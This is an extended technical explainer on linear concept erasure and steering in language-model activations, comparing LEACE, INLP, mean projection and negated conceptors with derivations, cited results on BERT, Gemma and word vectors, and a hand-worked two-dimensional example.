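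The formula also shows that LEACE, like the one-direction edits in the previous section, takes the activation's dot product with one vector and then moves the activation along a second vector by a matching amount. In mean projection, both vectors are s. In a round of INLP with a least-squares probe on centred activations, both are the probe's weights, S⁻¹s. LEACE uses the probe's weights for the dot product and moves the activation along s. INLP may need further rounds because moving along S⁻¹s generally does not make the class means equal.

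In the earlier example with one precise and one noisy entry, the mean squared edit is 2.51 for mean projection and 2.02 for LEACE.

The number of rounds INLP needs can also change when the same information is written in different coordinates. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an activation with two entries, one for the concept and one unrelated to it. Adding a multiple of the second entry to the first loses no information, because it can be undone, but it raises the number of rounds from one to two. LEACE does not have this problem. If we multiply all the activations by an invertible matrix, s and S change to match, and the new edited activations are the earlier edited activations multiplied by the same matrix.

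Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can make an activation longer. The matrix in the four-point example turns (1, 0), which has length 1, into (1, 1), which has length 1.41. When the researchers applied LEACE at every layer, the activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Both matrices send s to zero, so their mixture does too, and the activations remain guarded.

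### Gender and professions in BERT

*LEACE* tests the method on the biographies described earlier. The researchers took one vector per biography from BERT's last layer, removed gender, and measured how well a logistic regression classifier predicted the person's profession. For each profession, they also calculated the gap in true positive rates, which is the difference between the shares of women and men in that profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. They combined the gaps by taking their root mean square.

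| Activations and classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before the edit, the classifier favoured women in professions with many women and men in professions with many men. The correlation between this gender gap and the share of women in a profession was 0.867, and LEACE lowered it to 0.392. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but also restored about two thirds of the gap that the edit had removed.

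The gap can return because guardedness applies to men and women as a whole, while the true positive rate is measured within a profession. Suppose there are only two professions, surgeon and nurse, and a larger share of men than of women are surgeons. After LEACE, men and women have the same mean activation. If they also had the same mean within each profession, the men's overall mean would be closer to the surgeons' mean and the women's closer to the nurses', unless surgeons and nurses had the same mean. But then no linear classifier could tell the professions apart. He and colleagues prove more generally that if a two-class task is correlated with the concept and remains linearly readable, the concept must remain linearly readable within at least one of the task's classes.

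### Edit size and speed

The researchers also measured how far each method moved BERT's vectors and how well logistic regression could still predict gender afterward. They ran INLP and RLACE with between 1 and 100 deleted directions, while LEACE deleted only one. LEACE was the only method to reduce accuracy exactly to the level of always guessing the more common gender, and it moved the vectors only a small distance. RLACE came close to that accuracy, but INLP did not.

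LEACE was also about 100 times faster than RLACE, because it requires no gradient-based training. It needs only the mean of the activations, their covariance matrix and their covariance with the label. A program can update all three as it receives new activations, without storing the activations themselves.

The estimates of s and S are slightly off for data not used to fit LEACE, so some difference between the class means remains. He and colleagues show that if the concept was initially strong, the squared size of this difference in whitened space grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore requires about twice as many examples for the same precision.

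### Using the true label

LEACE has to estimate the label from the activation, because a deployed system usually doesn't know it. In research, the label is often available for every example. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a blog post by the research group that helped develop the method, derives the smallest possible edit for this case. It predicts the activation from the label by linear regression and subtracts the part that depends on the label. For a concept with two classes, the edited activation is

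x + (p − z)δ,

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the class means. If the classes are equally large, this moves every activation in one class by δ/2 and every activation in the other by −δ/2, so that the means meet halfway.

The oracle edit's mean squared size equals that of ordinary LEACE multiplied by the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on the activations can explain. In the example with one precise and one noisy entry, the regression explains 99% of the variance, so the sizes are nearly the same, at 2.00 for the oracle edit and 2.02 for ordinary LEACE. If the regression explained only 25%, the ordinary edit's mean squared size would be four times the oracle edit's. Ordinary LEACE therefore changes activations much more than the oracle edit does when a linear probe can barely detect the concept.

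However, the oracle version can make a concept easier for nonlinear probes to read. Suppose activations have one entry, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability for men and always 1 for women, and the groups are equally large. The mean is 0.5 for men and 1 for women. The oracle edit adds 0.25 for men and subtracts 0.25 for women, so men now have 0.25 or 1.25 and women have 0.75. The means are now equal, but every value reveals the person's gender, whereas a value of 1 was ambiguous before the edit.

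In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by the oracle version were often better at detecting the concept than networks trained on the original data. The post therefore advises against training deep networks on these activations and suggests using the oracle version with frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces it leaves. Ordinary LEACE calculates the edited activation from the original one alone, so it cannot add information about the label.

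### Steering as a special case

Researchers often change a language model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one while it runs. A common way to steer a model away from a concept is mean projection, which uses the average activations with and without the concept. *MidSteer* proves that mean projection is identical to LEACE if the activations have zero mean and are already white, meaning their covariance matrix is the identity.

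The proof is to set S = I and μ = 0 in the short formula. The formula then becomes x − s(sᵀx)/(sᵀs), which subtracts the component of x along s, and s points in the same direction as the difference between the class means. Real activations are not white, so steering in this way changes them more than necessary, although it still makes the class means equal and therefore defeats linear probes on the fitting data.

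LEACE also requires the covariance matrix, which a developer needs to estimate only once per model because it doesn't depend on the concept. *MidSteer* used 50,000 prompts to estimate it, but in a test on Llama 2 7B, using more than 5,000 made little difference to the results.

They also gave both methods a strength β, which multiplies the part they subtract. At β = 1, LEACE erases the concept exactly. In one experiment, they tried to stop language models from writing about horses. They edited the output of every attention layer, gave the models 80 kinds of prompt such as "Write a short story about a horse", and had another language model rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each text was to horses. They did the same with other concepts, including dogs, to measure collateral damage. For Qwen 2.5 7B, whose texts scored 8.7 on both concepts without any edit, the results were:

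| Strength β | Horses, steering | Horses, LEACE | Dogs, steering | Dogs, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

Using the covariance matrix helps. At β = 3, LEACE nearly eliminated horses and left dogs almost untouched, while plain steering damaged both. LEACE was less selective on Llama 2 7B, where the same strength cut the horse score from 8.6 to 0.2 but also cut the dog score from 8.7 to 4.0.

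At β = 1, which in theory gives complete linear erasure, both models kept writing about horses. One likely reason is that the edit changed only the attention outputs, so the word "horse" in the prompt could still reach later layers through the residual stream. The strengths that did change the text do not erase the concept in the theorem's sense. An edit of strength β changes the covariance between the activation and the label from s to (1 − β)s. At β = 3 the covariance is −2s, twice as large and in the opposite direction, so a retrained linear probe could read the concept again.

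## Graded removal with conceptors

A conceptor, C, is computed from a set of activations without labels, whereas INLP, mean projection and LEACE all use labels to find the directions they delete. The conceptor's gain is highest in the directions where those activations vary most. To remove a concept, researchers apply the complement, I − C, also called the negated conceptor.

### Deriving the formula

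Jaeger defined the conceptor C as the matrix with the lowest value of

average of ‖x − Cx‖² + λ‖C‖².

The average runs over the fitting activations x, and ‖C‖² is the sum of the squares of C's entries. The first term is zero if C is the identity matrix, which reproduces every activation exactly. The second term penalizes large matrices and is zero only when C is the zero matrix. The balance between the two terms is set by the positive number λ = 1/α², where α is the aperture, so a larger aperture means a weaker penalty.

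Multiplying out the squares turns the cost into

tr(R) − 2 tr(CR) + tr(C(R + λI)Cᵀ),

where R is the second-moment matrix and tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The derivative with respect to C is 2C(R + λI) − 2R. It is zero at the minimum, so C(R + λI) = R. None of R's eigenvalues is negative, so those of R + λI are at least λ and the matrix has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by this inverse gives

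C = R(R + λI)⁻¹.

There is only one minimum, because the cost curves upwards however C changes.

C has the same eigenvectors as R, so we can also find its gains one direction at a time. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue r, a gain of g leaves an average squared error of (1 − g)²r and adds λg² to the penalty. The sum is lowest at

g = r/(r + λ).

The negated conceptor keeps the remainder, 1 − g = λ/(r + λ).

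For the cloud in the two-dimensional picture, which has variances of 9 and 1 along its axes, the conceptor with λ = 1 has gains of 0.9 and 0.5. Its negation therefore multiplies the two components by 0.1 and 0.5. This reduces the standard deviations from 3 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.5, so the longer axis becomes the shorter one. In general, a direction along which the fitting data has variance r is left with variance rλ²/(r + λ)², which is at most λ/4 and reaches that maximum at r = λ.

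### A slope instead of a step

Deleting the top k directions by eigenvalue removes those directions completely and leaves the rest unchanged. The negated conceptor instead shrinks each direction by a fraction that increases smoothly with its eigenvalue, so it treats directions with almost equal eigenvalues almost equally. It keeps 90% of a direction whose eigenvalue is λ/9, 50% at λ and 10% at 9λ.

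The gradual slope makes it hard to separate directions with similar eigenvalues. At any aperture, the eigenvalue must increase 81-fold for the fraction kept to fall from 90% to 10%, because changing the aperture moves the curve without making it steeper. If the concept has an eigenvalue of 4 and a direction worth keeping has an eigenvalue of 2, no aperture will remove nearly all of the concept and keep nearly all of the other direction. With λ = 3, for example, the edit keeps 43% of the concept and 60% of the other direction.

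*A conceptor by any other name* points out that engineers and statisticians knew this formula long before Jaeger. Ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, produces a conceptor when the activations are both the inputs and the targets. The same gains appear in the Wiener filter, which Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov developed in the 1940s to recover signals from noise. If a signal has variance r and the added noise has variance λ, the best linear estimate of the signal is the observation multiplied by r/(r + λ).

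Under this interpretation, a conceptor estimates the concept's share of an activation, and the negated conceptor subtracts that estimate. The parameter λ is the variance of the rest of the activation. The estimate is best only if that variance is equal in all directions, which is rarely true in a language model. When the variance is uneven, the post suggests a whitened version.

When the vectors of a concept's examples span the entire space, deleting their span leaves nothing. Liu, Sedoc and Ungar (2018) had this problem in *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors* when they tried to reduce the influence of very common words, such as "the" and "of", on sentence vectors. A negated conceptor could still shrink the directions where the common words' vectors varied most. On pairs of sentences from clinical records, the resulting similarities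 agreed with human ratings better than those from deleting only the leading direction.

### Softening a cutoff in word vectors

The same three researchers compared soft and hard removal more thoroughly in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018). Mu and Viswanath had found that the directions of greatest variation in word vectors largely reflect how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning. They therefore deleted the top three directions from Word2Vec, a set of vectors trained on Google News, and the top two from GloVe. Liu and colleagues instead used a negated conceptor, fitted to words that appear at least 200 times in Wikipedia, with an aperture of 2 (λ = 0.25) for both sets.

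The table gives some of the results. For words and sentences, the score is the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings, multiplied by 100. For dialogue, it is the percentage of turns in which a neural network correctly identified what a user wanted from a restaurant.

| Test | Word2Vec, original | Word2Vec, hard | Word2Vec, soft | GloVe, original | GloVe, hard | GloVe, soft |
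|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 (words) | 44.2 | 45.1 | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| SimVerb-3500 (verbs) | 36.4 | 36.5 | 38.3 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| MTurk (words) | 68.2 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| STS 2012 (sentences) | 57.2 | 57.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| STS 2015 (sentences) | 62.7 | 63.4 | 67.2 | 47.2 | 57.3 | 63.7 |
| Dialogue | 74.0 | 85.1 | 85.6 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 92.4 |

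The soft version beat the hard one in 12 of 14 comparisons on word similarity and 8 of 10 on sentence similarity. Its worst result, on the 2012 sentences with Word2Vec, was due to one group of sentence pairs whose correlation fell from 53.2 to 35.1. Neither method visibly improved fastText, a third set of word vectors. The two methods performed equally well in text classification, probably because a classifier with enough training data can adapt to either edit.

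Haghighatkhah and colleagues later raised the SimLex-999 score of GloVe vectors by deleting random directions, so a better similarity score does not prove that an edit removed word frequency.

### Variance without labels

The formula's only inputs are λ and R, and R contains no labels. A researcher can therefore influence what a conceptor removes only by choosing the activations and the point from which to measure them. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted conceptors to activations from responses that showed a trait, such as sycophancy. They note that such a conceptor describes how these activations differ from one another, not how they differ from activations without the trait.

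In the earlier example, two clouds lie side by side like lanes of a road. Suppose the variance along the road is 9, and the lanes for men and women lie 0.5 to either side of the centre line, so the variance across it is 0.25. With λ = 1, the negated conceptor keeps 10% of the component along the road and 80% of the component across it. A frozen gender probe therefore loses only a fifth of its signal, while a frozen readout of anything along the road loses nine tenths. LEACE would instead delete the direction across the road and leave the direction along it unchanged.

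The examples used to fit a conceptor should therefore vary in the concept and in little else. For its persona example, *A conceptor by any other name* uses vectors that each average about a thousand things a character said, so the topics of conversation mostly cancel out. Other researchers use lists of words related to the concept, and the choice of list matters. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) attributes disappointing early results on BERT to using the wrong words.

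In the extreme case, a researcher replaces each class with its mean and fits the conceptor to the two means, measured from their midpoint. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* shows that this conceptor acts on a single direction, the difference δ between the means, with a gain of ‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + 4λ). Its negation is a softened form of mean projection. The method again requires class labels, which are needed to compute the means.

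Centring also changes what a conceptor removes. If we measure activations from zero, R equals their covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is their mean. When the mean is large, the conceptor's strongest direction may just be that of μ, which all the activations share whatever their gender or sentiment. Jaeger did not centre his data, but the forum post argues that centring is the right choice for concepts. The edit should then use the same centre c and replace x with c + (I − C)(x − c), so that it doesn't shrink the mean too.

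A researcher can centre a conceptor fitted only to positive reviews on the mean of those reviews or on the midpoint between positive and negative ones. Using the positive mean discards the distance between the positive and negative reviews. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* measured the effect in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by fitting conceptors to some kinds of review and testing them on another. With the positive mean as the centre, the positive-only conceptor's 20 strongest directions contained 52% of the squared length of the difference between positive and negative reviews. With the midpoint, they contained 78%, about as much as for a conceptor fitted to both classes.

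### Fitting both poles of a concept

Fitting a conceptor to both poles, meaning the two opposing sides of a concept, is now common for steering. The pooled covariance has two sources:

R_pool = R_w + pqδδᵀ, with R_w = pR₊ + qR₋.

R₊ and R₋ are the covariances of the positive and negative examples around their own means, and p and q are the two groups' shares of the data. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, from November 2026, proves that the pooled conceptor is the sum of three parts:

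- The average pole filter is pC₊ + qC₋, the weighted average of the conceptors that one would get by fitting each pole separately around its own mean.
- The covariance shape term is the conceptor of R_w minus the average pole filter. It is zero only if both poles vary in the same way.
- The mean separation term is what δ adds, and it acts along a single direction.

A one-dimensional example shows where the parts come from. Let λ = 1, and let the poles be equally large, with variances of 1 and 9 and means 4 apart. Separate conceptors would have gains of 0.5 and 0.9, so the average pole filter is 0.7. The average variance of 5 gives a gain of 5/6, or 0.833. This is higher than 0.7 because the gain rises more slowly as variance grows, and the difference of 0.133 is the covariance shape term. The separation between the means adds ¼ × 4² = 4 to the variance, for a total of 9. This raises the gain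 to 0.9, and the increase of 0.067 is the mean separation term.

With more dimensions, the proof starts by writing the conceptor as C = I − λ(R + λI)⁻¹. Adding pqδδᵀ to R changes this inverse along one direction only, by a standard identity called the Sherman–Morrison formula. With A = R_w + λI, the mean separation term is

λpq / (1 + pqδᵀA⁻¹δ) · (A⁻¹δ)(A⁻¹δ)ᵀ.

Its direction, A⁻¹δ, is the difference between the means, with less weight on directions in which each pole varies widely. As λ shrinks, this approaches the direction of a least-squares probe, although the conceptor is computed without pole labels. Swapping labels between examples would change the sizes of the three parts but not their sum.

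The negated conceptor subtracts all three parts, including the average pole filter, which does not depend on the separation between the poles. Much of the variation within a pole may come from topic or wording, so removing sentiment this way also weakens some of that variation.

The paper tested the parts on differences δ between class means in held-out groups of text. It reported a conceptor's squared error in reconstructing δ as a share of δ's squared length. Since δ − Cδ = (I − C)δ, this is also the share that survives the negated conceptor. For political stance in Gemma 2 2B, 20.9% survived negation of the average pole filter alone. Adding the mean separation term lowered this only to 20.7%, while adding the covariance shape term lowered it to 17.9%. Most of the difference between the poles therefore disappeared because it lay in directions where each pole already varied.

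For sentiment, the mean separation term helped more than the shape term in four of the five models. Using all three parts together removed the most in every comparison, as expected, because each added term can only increase the conceptor's gains. A fairer test compared only the 20 strongest directions of each version, as plain projections with equal gains. The pooled conceptor's directions captured more of the unseen difference in 251 of 270 comparisons, by 10.6 percentage points on average.

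### Why a negated conceptor never erases a concept

The expression C = I − λ(R + λI)⁻¹ also shows that

I − C = λ(R + λI)⁻¹.

At any finite aperture, λ is positive, so this matrix has the inverse I + R/λ. Anyone who knows R and λ can recover the original activation exactly by multiplying the edited one by this inverse.

A negated conceptor cannot make a concept linearly guarded unless it already was. Let s be the covariance between the activations and the label. The edit changes it to (I − C)s, which is zero only if s is zero, because I − C is invertible. By the equivalence behind LEACE between zero covariance and linear guardedness, if s is not zero, a linear probe can still beat a constant guess after the edit. This holds for any choice of fitting data and any centre.

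As the aperture grows without bound, the gain approaches 1 wherever r is above zero. The negated conceptor then approaches a hard projection that deletes every direction in which the fitting data vary at all. If they vary in all directions, this projection is the zero matrix. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted each conceptor to 200 sentences, fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the projection would delete at most 200 directions. It would guard the concept on those sentences by removing every difference between them.

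A practical probe may still lose accuracy before that limit. To undo the edit, it has to multiply its weights along each direction by 1 + r/λ. With λ = 1, this factor is 10 for r = 9 and 10,001 for r = 10,000. Regularization discourages such large weights, and rounding errors grow with them. Razdan and Balamurugan's retrained probes were as accurate after the edit as before it, but they did not need such large weights. At their aperture of 0.05, the highest gain in any of the 21 conceptors was 0.17, so the negated conceptors kept at least 83% of every direction.

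### NOT, AND and OR

Jaeger defined logical operations that combine conceptors without going back to the activations. For example, NOT C is I − C. The table shows the effect of each operation along a direction where the correlation matrices behind conceptors C and B have eigenvalues r and q, with λ = 1. The last column uses r = 9 and q = 1, so the original gains are 0.9 and 0.5.

| Operation | Formula | Resulting eigenvalue | Resulting gain |
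|---|---|---|---|
| NOT C | I − C | 1/r | 0.10 |
| C OR B | NOT (NOT C AND NOT B) | r + q | 0.91 |
| C AND B | (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹ | 1/(1/r + 1/q) | 0.47 |

OR adds the two second-moment matrices, much like merging the datasets, so its gain is high in directions where either dataset varies a lot, while the gain of AND is high only where both do. If a conceptor C has zero gain in some direction, C⁻¹ does not exist, so Jaeger uses a limit, which restricts AND to directions where both conceptors have nonzero gain.

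For hard projections, OR gives the combined span of two subspaces and AND gives their intersection. With partial gains, some laws of ordinary logic fail. C OR C should equal C, but it has the gains of C at √2 times the aperture, so a gain of 0.5 becomes 0.67. Combining overlapping lists with OR can therefore remove more than a researcher intended. C AND NOT C should be zero, but it has a gain of 0.33 where C has a gain of 0.5.

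Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, fitted one conceptor to pronouns, one to a longer list of gendered words such as "prince" and "princess", and one to first names. They combined the three with OR and negated the result. To measure bias, they compared how closely words about careers and words about family were associated with male and female names. A score of zero means no difference between male and female names.

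Before any edit, the score was 1.78 in GloVe and 1.81 in Word2Vec. In GloVe, negating the conceptor for pronouns lowered the score to 0.13, but negating the one for names lowered it only to 0.78, so the choice of word list again made a large difference. Pooling all the words into one list gave 0.35 in GloVe and 1.40 in Word2Vec. Combining the separate lists' conceptors with OR gave −0.51 in GloVe and 0.84 in Word2Vec.

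Karve and colleagues conclude that OR generally works better than pooling. They compared the two methods on three sets of word vectors and three pairs of topics, for nine comparisons in total. OR brought the score closer to zero than pooling did in five, tied in one and left it further from zero in three. Results on BERT were less consistent.

Some of OR's advantage may come from removing more from the activations. Pooling three lists of equal length averages their second-moment matrices, while OR adds them. OR at a given aperture therefore has the same effect as pooling at √3 times that aperture. This stronger removal could also explain why some scores went past zero. When the lists differ in length, OR weights each list equally, while pooling weights each word equally.

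AND and NOT together can exclude one concept from another. To remove gender but protect profession, we can fit a conceptor to each and apply

I − (C_gender AND NOT C_profession).

Suppose the gender conceptor has a gain of 0.9 along two directions, and the profession conceptor has gains of 0.1 and 0.9 along them. Negating the gender conceptor alone would keep 10% of the activation along each direction. The combined edit keeps 18% along the first, which profession barely uses, and 90% along the second, which both concepts use. The second direction therefore still carries gender information, so protecting profession this way works well only when the two concepts mostly use different directions.

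Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested such combinations for steering on pairs like political leaning and sentiment, or abortion and LGBTQ rights. They found that AND works only for concepts that share many directions, while AND with NOT also works for concepts that share few.

### What normalisation does to shrinkage

In most current language models, each layer receives a normalised copy of the activation. The model divides the activation by the typical size of its entries, in some designs after subtracting their average, and then applies fixed weights. If an edit halves the entire activation, normalisation cancels the change and the layer receives the same copy as before. Shrinking an activation therefore affects what the layer receives only if some directions shrink more than others.

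Rescaling can enlarge a component that the edit has shrunk. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, the negated conceptor turns the activation (3, 1) into (0.3, 0.5). Rescaled to length 1, the original is (0.95, 0.32) and the edited version is (0.51, 0.86). The edit halved the second component, but the next layer receives a value almost three times as large as it would have without the edit.

Normalisation also limits what a larger aperture can achieve. Once λ is far below every eigenvalue, the negated conceptor keeps about λ/r of each direction. Halving λ again then roughly halves the whole activation, and the normalisation cancels the change. Uniform shrinkage can still do harm in the middle of a model, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised activation. If an edit shrinks the activation to a tenth of its size, the next layer's output becomes ten times as large relative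 to it.

The cancellation applies only to edits that shrink activations towards zero. A centred edit shrinks them towards their mean, and normalisation generally does not undo a uniform change in distance from the mean. Razdan and Balamurugan used a centred edit and then doubled the remaining distance from the mean. After doubling, the distance along a direction is smaller than it began only if the conceptor's gain in that direction is above 0.5. All their gains were well below 0.5, so the complete edit increased the distance along every direction.

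## The three methods on one worked example

We apply null-space projection, LEACE and two versions of a conceptor to the same two-dimensional data, an example small enough to calculate by hand. We then compare how far each one moves the activations with how much of the concept it removes.

### The data and the best probe

Suppose activations have two entries, x₁ and x₂. Half of the activations come from sentences about women and have mean (1, 0), and half come from sentences about men and have mean (−1, 0). Within each class, the activations are normally distributed with a covariance matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, 4).

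LEACE also uses the covariance matrix S of all the activations together. The class means differ only in x₁, where they are 1 and −1. Pooling the classes therefore adds 1² = 1 to the variance of x₁ and changes nothing else, so S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 4).

The simplest frozen readout uses only x₁. Its class gap, the difference between its average value for women and for men, is 2. Predicting "woman" whenever x₁ is above zero is correct 84.1% of the time.

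A probe can do better by using x₂ as well, even though x₂ has the same distribution in both classes. Within each class, x₁ tends to be high when x₂ is high, so the probe can use x₂ to subtract part of the noise in x₁. The best weights are the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference between the means, which is proportional to (4, −1). The score 4x₁ − x₂ averages 4 for women and −4 for men. Its variance within each class is 16 × 1 − 8 × 1 + 4 = 12, so its standard deviation is 3.46. The averages are therefore 1.155 standard deviations from zero, which gives an accuracy of 87.6%.

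### The hard edits

The class means differ along (1, 0), so mean projection maps every activation (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). The mean squared edit is the average of x₁², which is 2.

For LEACE, the covariance between the activation and the label is s = (½, 0), and the inverse of S has rows (4, −1)/7 and (−1, 2)/7. The prediction of the label is then u = (4x₁ − x₂)/14, with a variance of 1/7, and the LEACE formula gives

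r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − ((4x₁ − x₂)/4, 0) = (x₂/4, x₂).

LEACE therefore replaces x₁ with x₂/4, the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. The mean squared edit is the average of (x₁ − x₂/4)², which is 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. This is one eighth smaller than the mean projection edit, because x₂ can predict one eighth of x₁'s variance. The oracle edit, which uses the true labels, would have a mean squared size of 1.

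After mean projection or LEACE, the activation depends only on x₂, so the class gap is 0 and every probe has an accuracy of 50%. Nonlinear probes fail only because the two classes have the same covariance. The choice between the two edits affects only a frozen readout, since a retrained probe can convert (0, x₂) into (x₂/4, x₂). After LEACE, a frozen readout of x₁ still has a correlation of 0.35 with its original value, while after mean projection the readout is always zero.

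INLP first deletes a different direction, (4, −1), which it takes from the weights of a logistic regression probe. The mean squared edit is 28/17, or about 1.65, which is smaller than LEACE's. However, the class means still differ by 0.12 in x₁ and now differ by 0.47 in x₂, so a new probe reaches 54.7% accuracy. A second round deletes the only remaining dimension, which sets every activation to zero and raises the mean squared edit to 6, the total variance of the data.

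### The two conceptors

The first conceptor uses all the activations and an aperture of 1, so λ = 1. S + I has rows (3, 1) and (1, 5) and a determinant of 14. The negated conceptor I − C is its inverse, with rows (5, −1)/14 and (−1, 3)/14. It maps an activation to

((5x₁ − x₂)/14, (3x₂ − x₁)/14).

The edit subtracts Cx, where C has rows (9, 1)/14 and (1, 11)/14. The average squared change is 184/196 = 0.94 in the first entry and 508/196 = 2.59 in the second, a total of 3.53. The difference between the class means shrinks from (2, 0) to (0.71, −0.14).

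The second conceptor uses only the two class means, again with λ = 1. Their second-moment matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the gain is ½ along x₁ and 0 along x₂. The negated conceptor maps each activation to (x₁/2, x₂), which gives a mean squared edit of 2/4 = 0.5 and a class gap of 1. According to *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, fitting only the women's mean, measured from the midpoint between the classes, would give the same matrix.

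The table shows how each edit changes the activation (3, 2) and the data as a whole. The gap is measured with a frozen readout of the first entry, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best linear probe after retraining.

| Edit | (3, 2) becomes | Mean squared edit | Class gap | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 0 | 2 | 87.6% |
| Mean projection | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 50% |
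| INLP, one round | (0.65, 2.59) | 1.65 | 0.12 | 54.7% |
| LEACE | (0.5, 2) | 1.75 | 0 | 50% |
| Negated conceptor, all data | (0.93, 0.21) | 3.53 | 0.71 | 87.6% |
| Negated conceptor, class means | (1.5, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 87.6% |

### Why the largest edit leaves the concept readable

The conceptor for all the data makes the largest edit in the table, about twice the size of LEACE's. It reduces the total variance by 94%, from 6 to 0.39, but a retrained probe still identifies gender exactly as well as before the edit.

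The edit is large because removal subtracts Cx, and Jaeger's formula fits C so that Cx reproduces the activation x. A closer fit therefore means a larger edit. LEACE instead makes the part it subtracts as small as possible.

The negated conceptor also makes most of its change along a direction that has little to do with gender. The eigenvalues of S are 4.41 and 1.59. The stronger direction, (0.38, 0.92), runs mostly along x₂, and the edit keeps only 18% of an activation's component along it. The weaker direction, (0.92, −0.38), accounts for 85% of the squared length of the difference between the class means, but the edit keeps 39% of the component along it. As a result, 83% of the mean squared edit falls along the stronger direction.

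What remains is enough for a retrained probe because the edit is invertible. If y₁ and y₂ are the entries of the edited activation, a probe with weights (11, −1) computes

11y₁ − y₂ = (55x₁ − 11x₂ + x₁ − 3x₂)/14 = 4x₁ − x₂,

which is the best probe's original score for every activation. For the conceptor fitted to the class means, the weights (8, −1) do the same.

Here the edit removes nearly all the variance, and the accuracy of retrained probes still does not change. In Razdan and Balamurugan's experiment, retrained probes also lost no accuracy, but that could have been because the edit was small.

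About 69% of the fall in the class gap comes from variation within the classes rather than from the difference between women and men. Suppose we fit a conceptor to women only, measured from their own mean, so that the fitting data contain no difference between the classes. Its negation, with rows (5, −1)/9 and (−1, 2)/9, lowers the gap from 2 to 1.11. Fitting to men only gives the same matrix because their covariance is the same. The only other part of the decomposition in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* is the mean separation term, which lowers the gap further to 0.71.

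### What a frozen readout receives

The class gap does not fully determine how a frozen readout behaves, because an edit can also change the spread within each class. Suppose a later layer reacts only when the first entry is above 1. Without an edit, it reacts to 50% of women's activations and 2.3% of men's. The edits change this as follows:

- After mean projection, it never reacts.
- After LEACE, it reacts to 2.3% of each class, because x₂/4 still varies.
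- After the negated conceptor for all the data, it reacts to about 2% of women's activations and almost none of men's.
- After the negated conceptor for the class means, it reacts to 16% of women's activations and 0.1% of men's.

For this layer, the conceptor fitted to all the data suppresses the response to women about as well as LEACE does, although it erases nothing.

The same conceptor edit, however, improves a readout that only checks whether the first entry is above zero, raising its accuracy at identifying women and men from 84.1% to 87.4%. The edit shrinks the gap between the classes to 36% of its original size, but it shrinks the standard deviation within each class even more, to 31%. The new first entry is proportional to 5x₁ − x₂, which is close to the best probe's 4x₁ − x₂. Like the probe, the edit subtracts a fraction of x₂ from x₁, which removes noise that the two entries share.

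It also moves some information about gender into the second entry. Before the edit, x₂ alone could not distinguish women from men. Afterwards, the second entry is (3x₂ − x₁)/14, and a readout of that entry can identify gender with 57.1% accuracy. The conceptor's axes are tilted relative to the difference between the class means, so shrinking activations by different amounts along those axes rotates the difference. The conceptor for the class means does not do this, because one of its axes lies exactly along the difference.

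### A graded form of LEACE

The conceptor for the class means is a softened mean projection, and softening LEACE in a similar way might give a smaller edit. LEACE reduces the covariance between the activation and the label to zero. A graded version leaves a fraction 1 − g of this covariance, where g is between 0 and 1, while changing the activations as little as possible.

Let d be the vector that the edit subtracts from the activation. The covariance between the activation and the label has to fall from s to (1 − g)s, so the covariance between d and the label must be gs. Since the edit is affine, each entry dᵢ is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. By the derivation of LEACE, any such sum has the same covariance with u, the linear prediction of the label, as with the label. The covariance between dᵢ and u must therefore be gsᵢ.

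We can split dᵢ into a multiple of u and a remainder that is uncorrelated with u. The variance of u is sᵀS⁻¹s, so the multiple has to be gsᵢ/(sᵀS⁻¹s) to produce the required covariance. The remainder contributes nothing to that covariance and can only increase the mean square of dᵢ. The smallest edit has no remainder, which gives

d = g · s · u / (sᵀS⁻¹s).

This is g times the vector that LEACE subtracts. Its mean squared size is g²‖s‖²/(sᵀS⁻¹s), where ‖s‖² is the sum of the squares of s's entries. In the example, ‖s‖² is ¼ and sᵀS⁻¹s is 1/7, so the mean squared edit is 1.75g².

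*MidSteer* applies this edit, with the strength β in place of g. The paper proves that the edit is the smallest possible at β = 2, but gives no separate proof for β below 1. The argument above works for any value of g, including those below 1.

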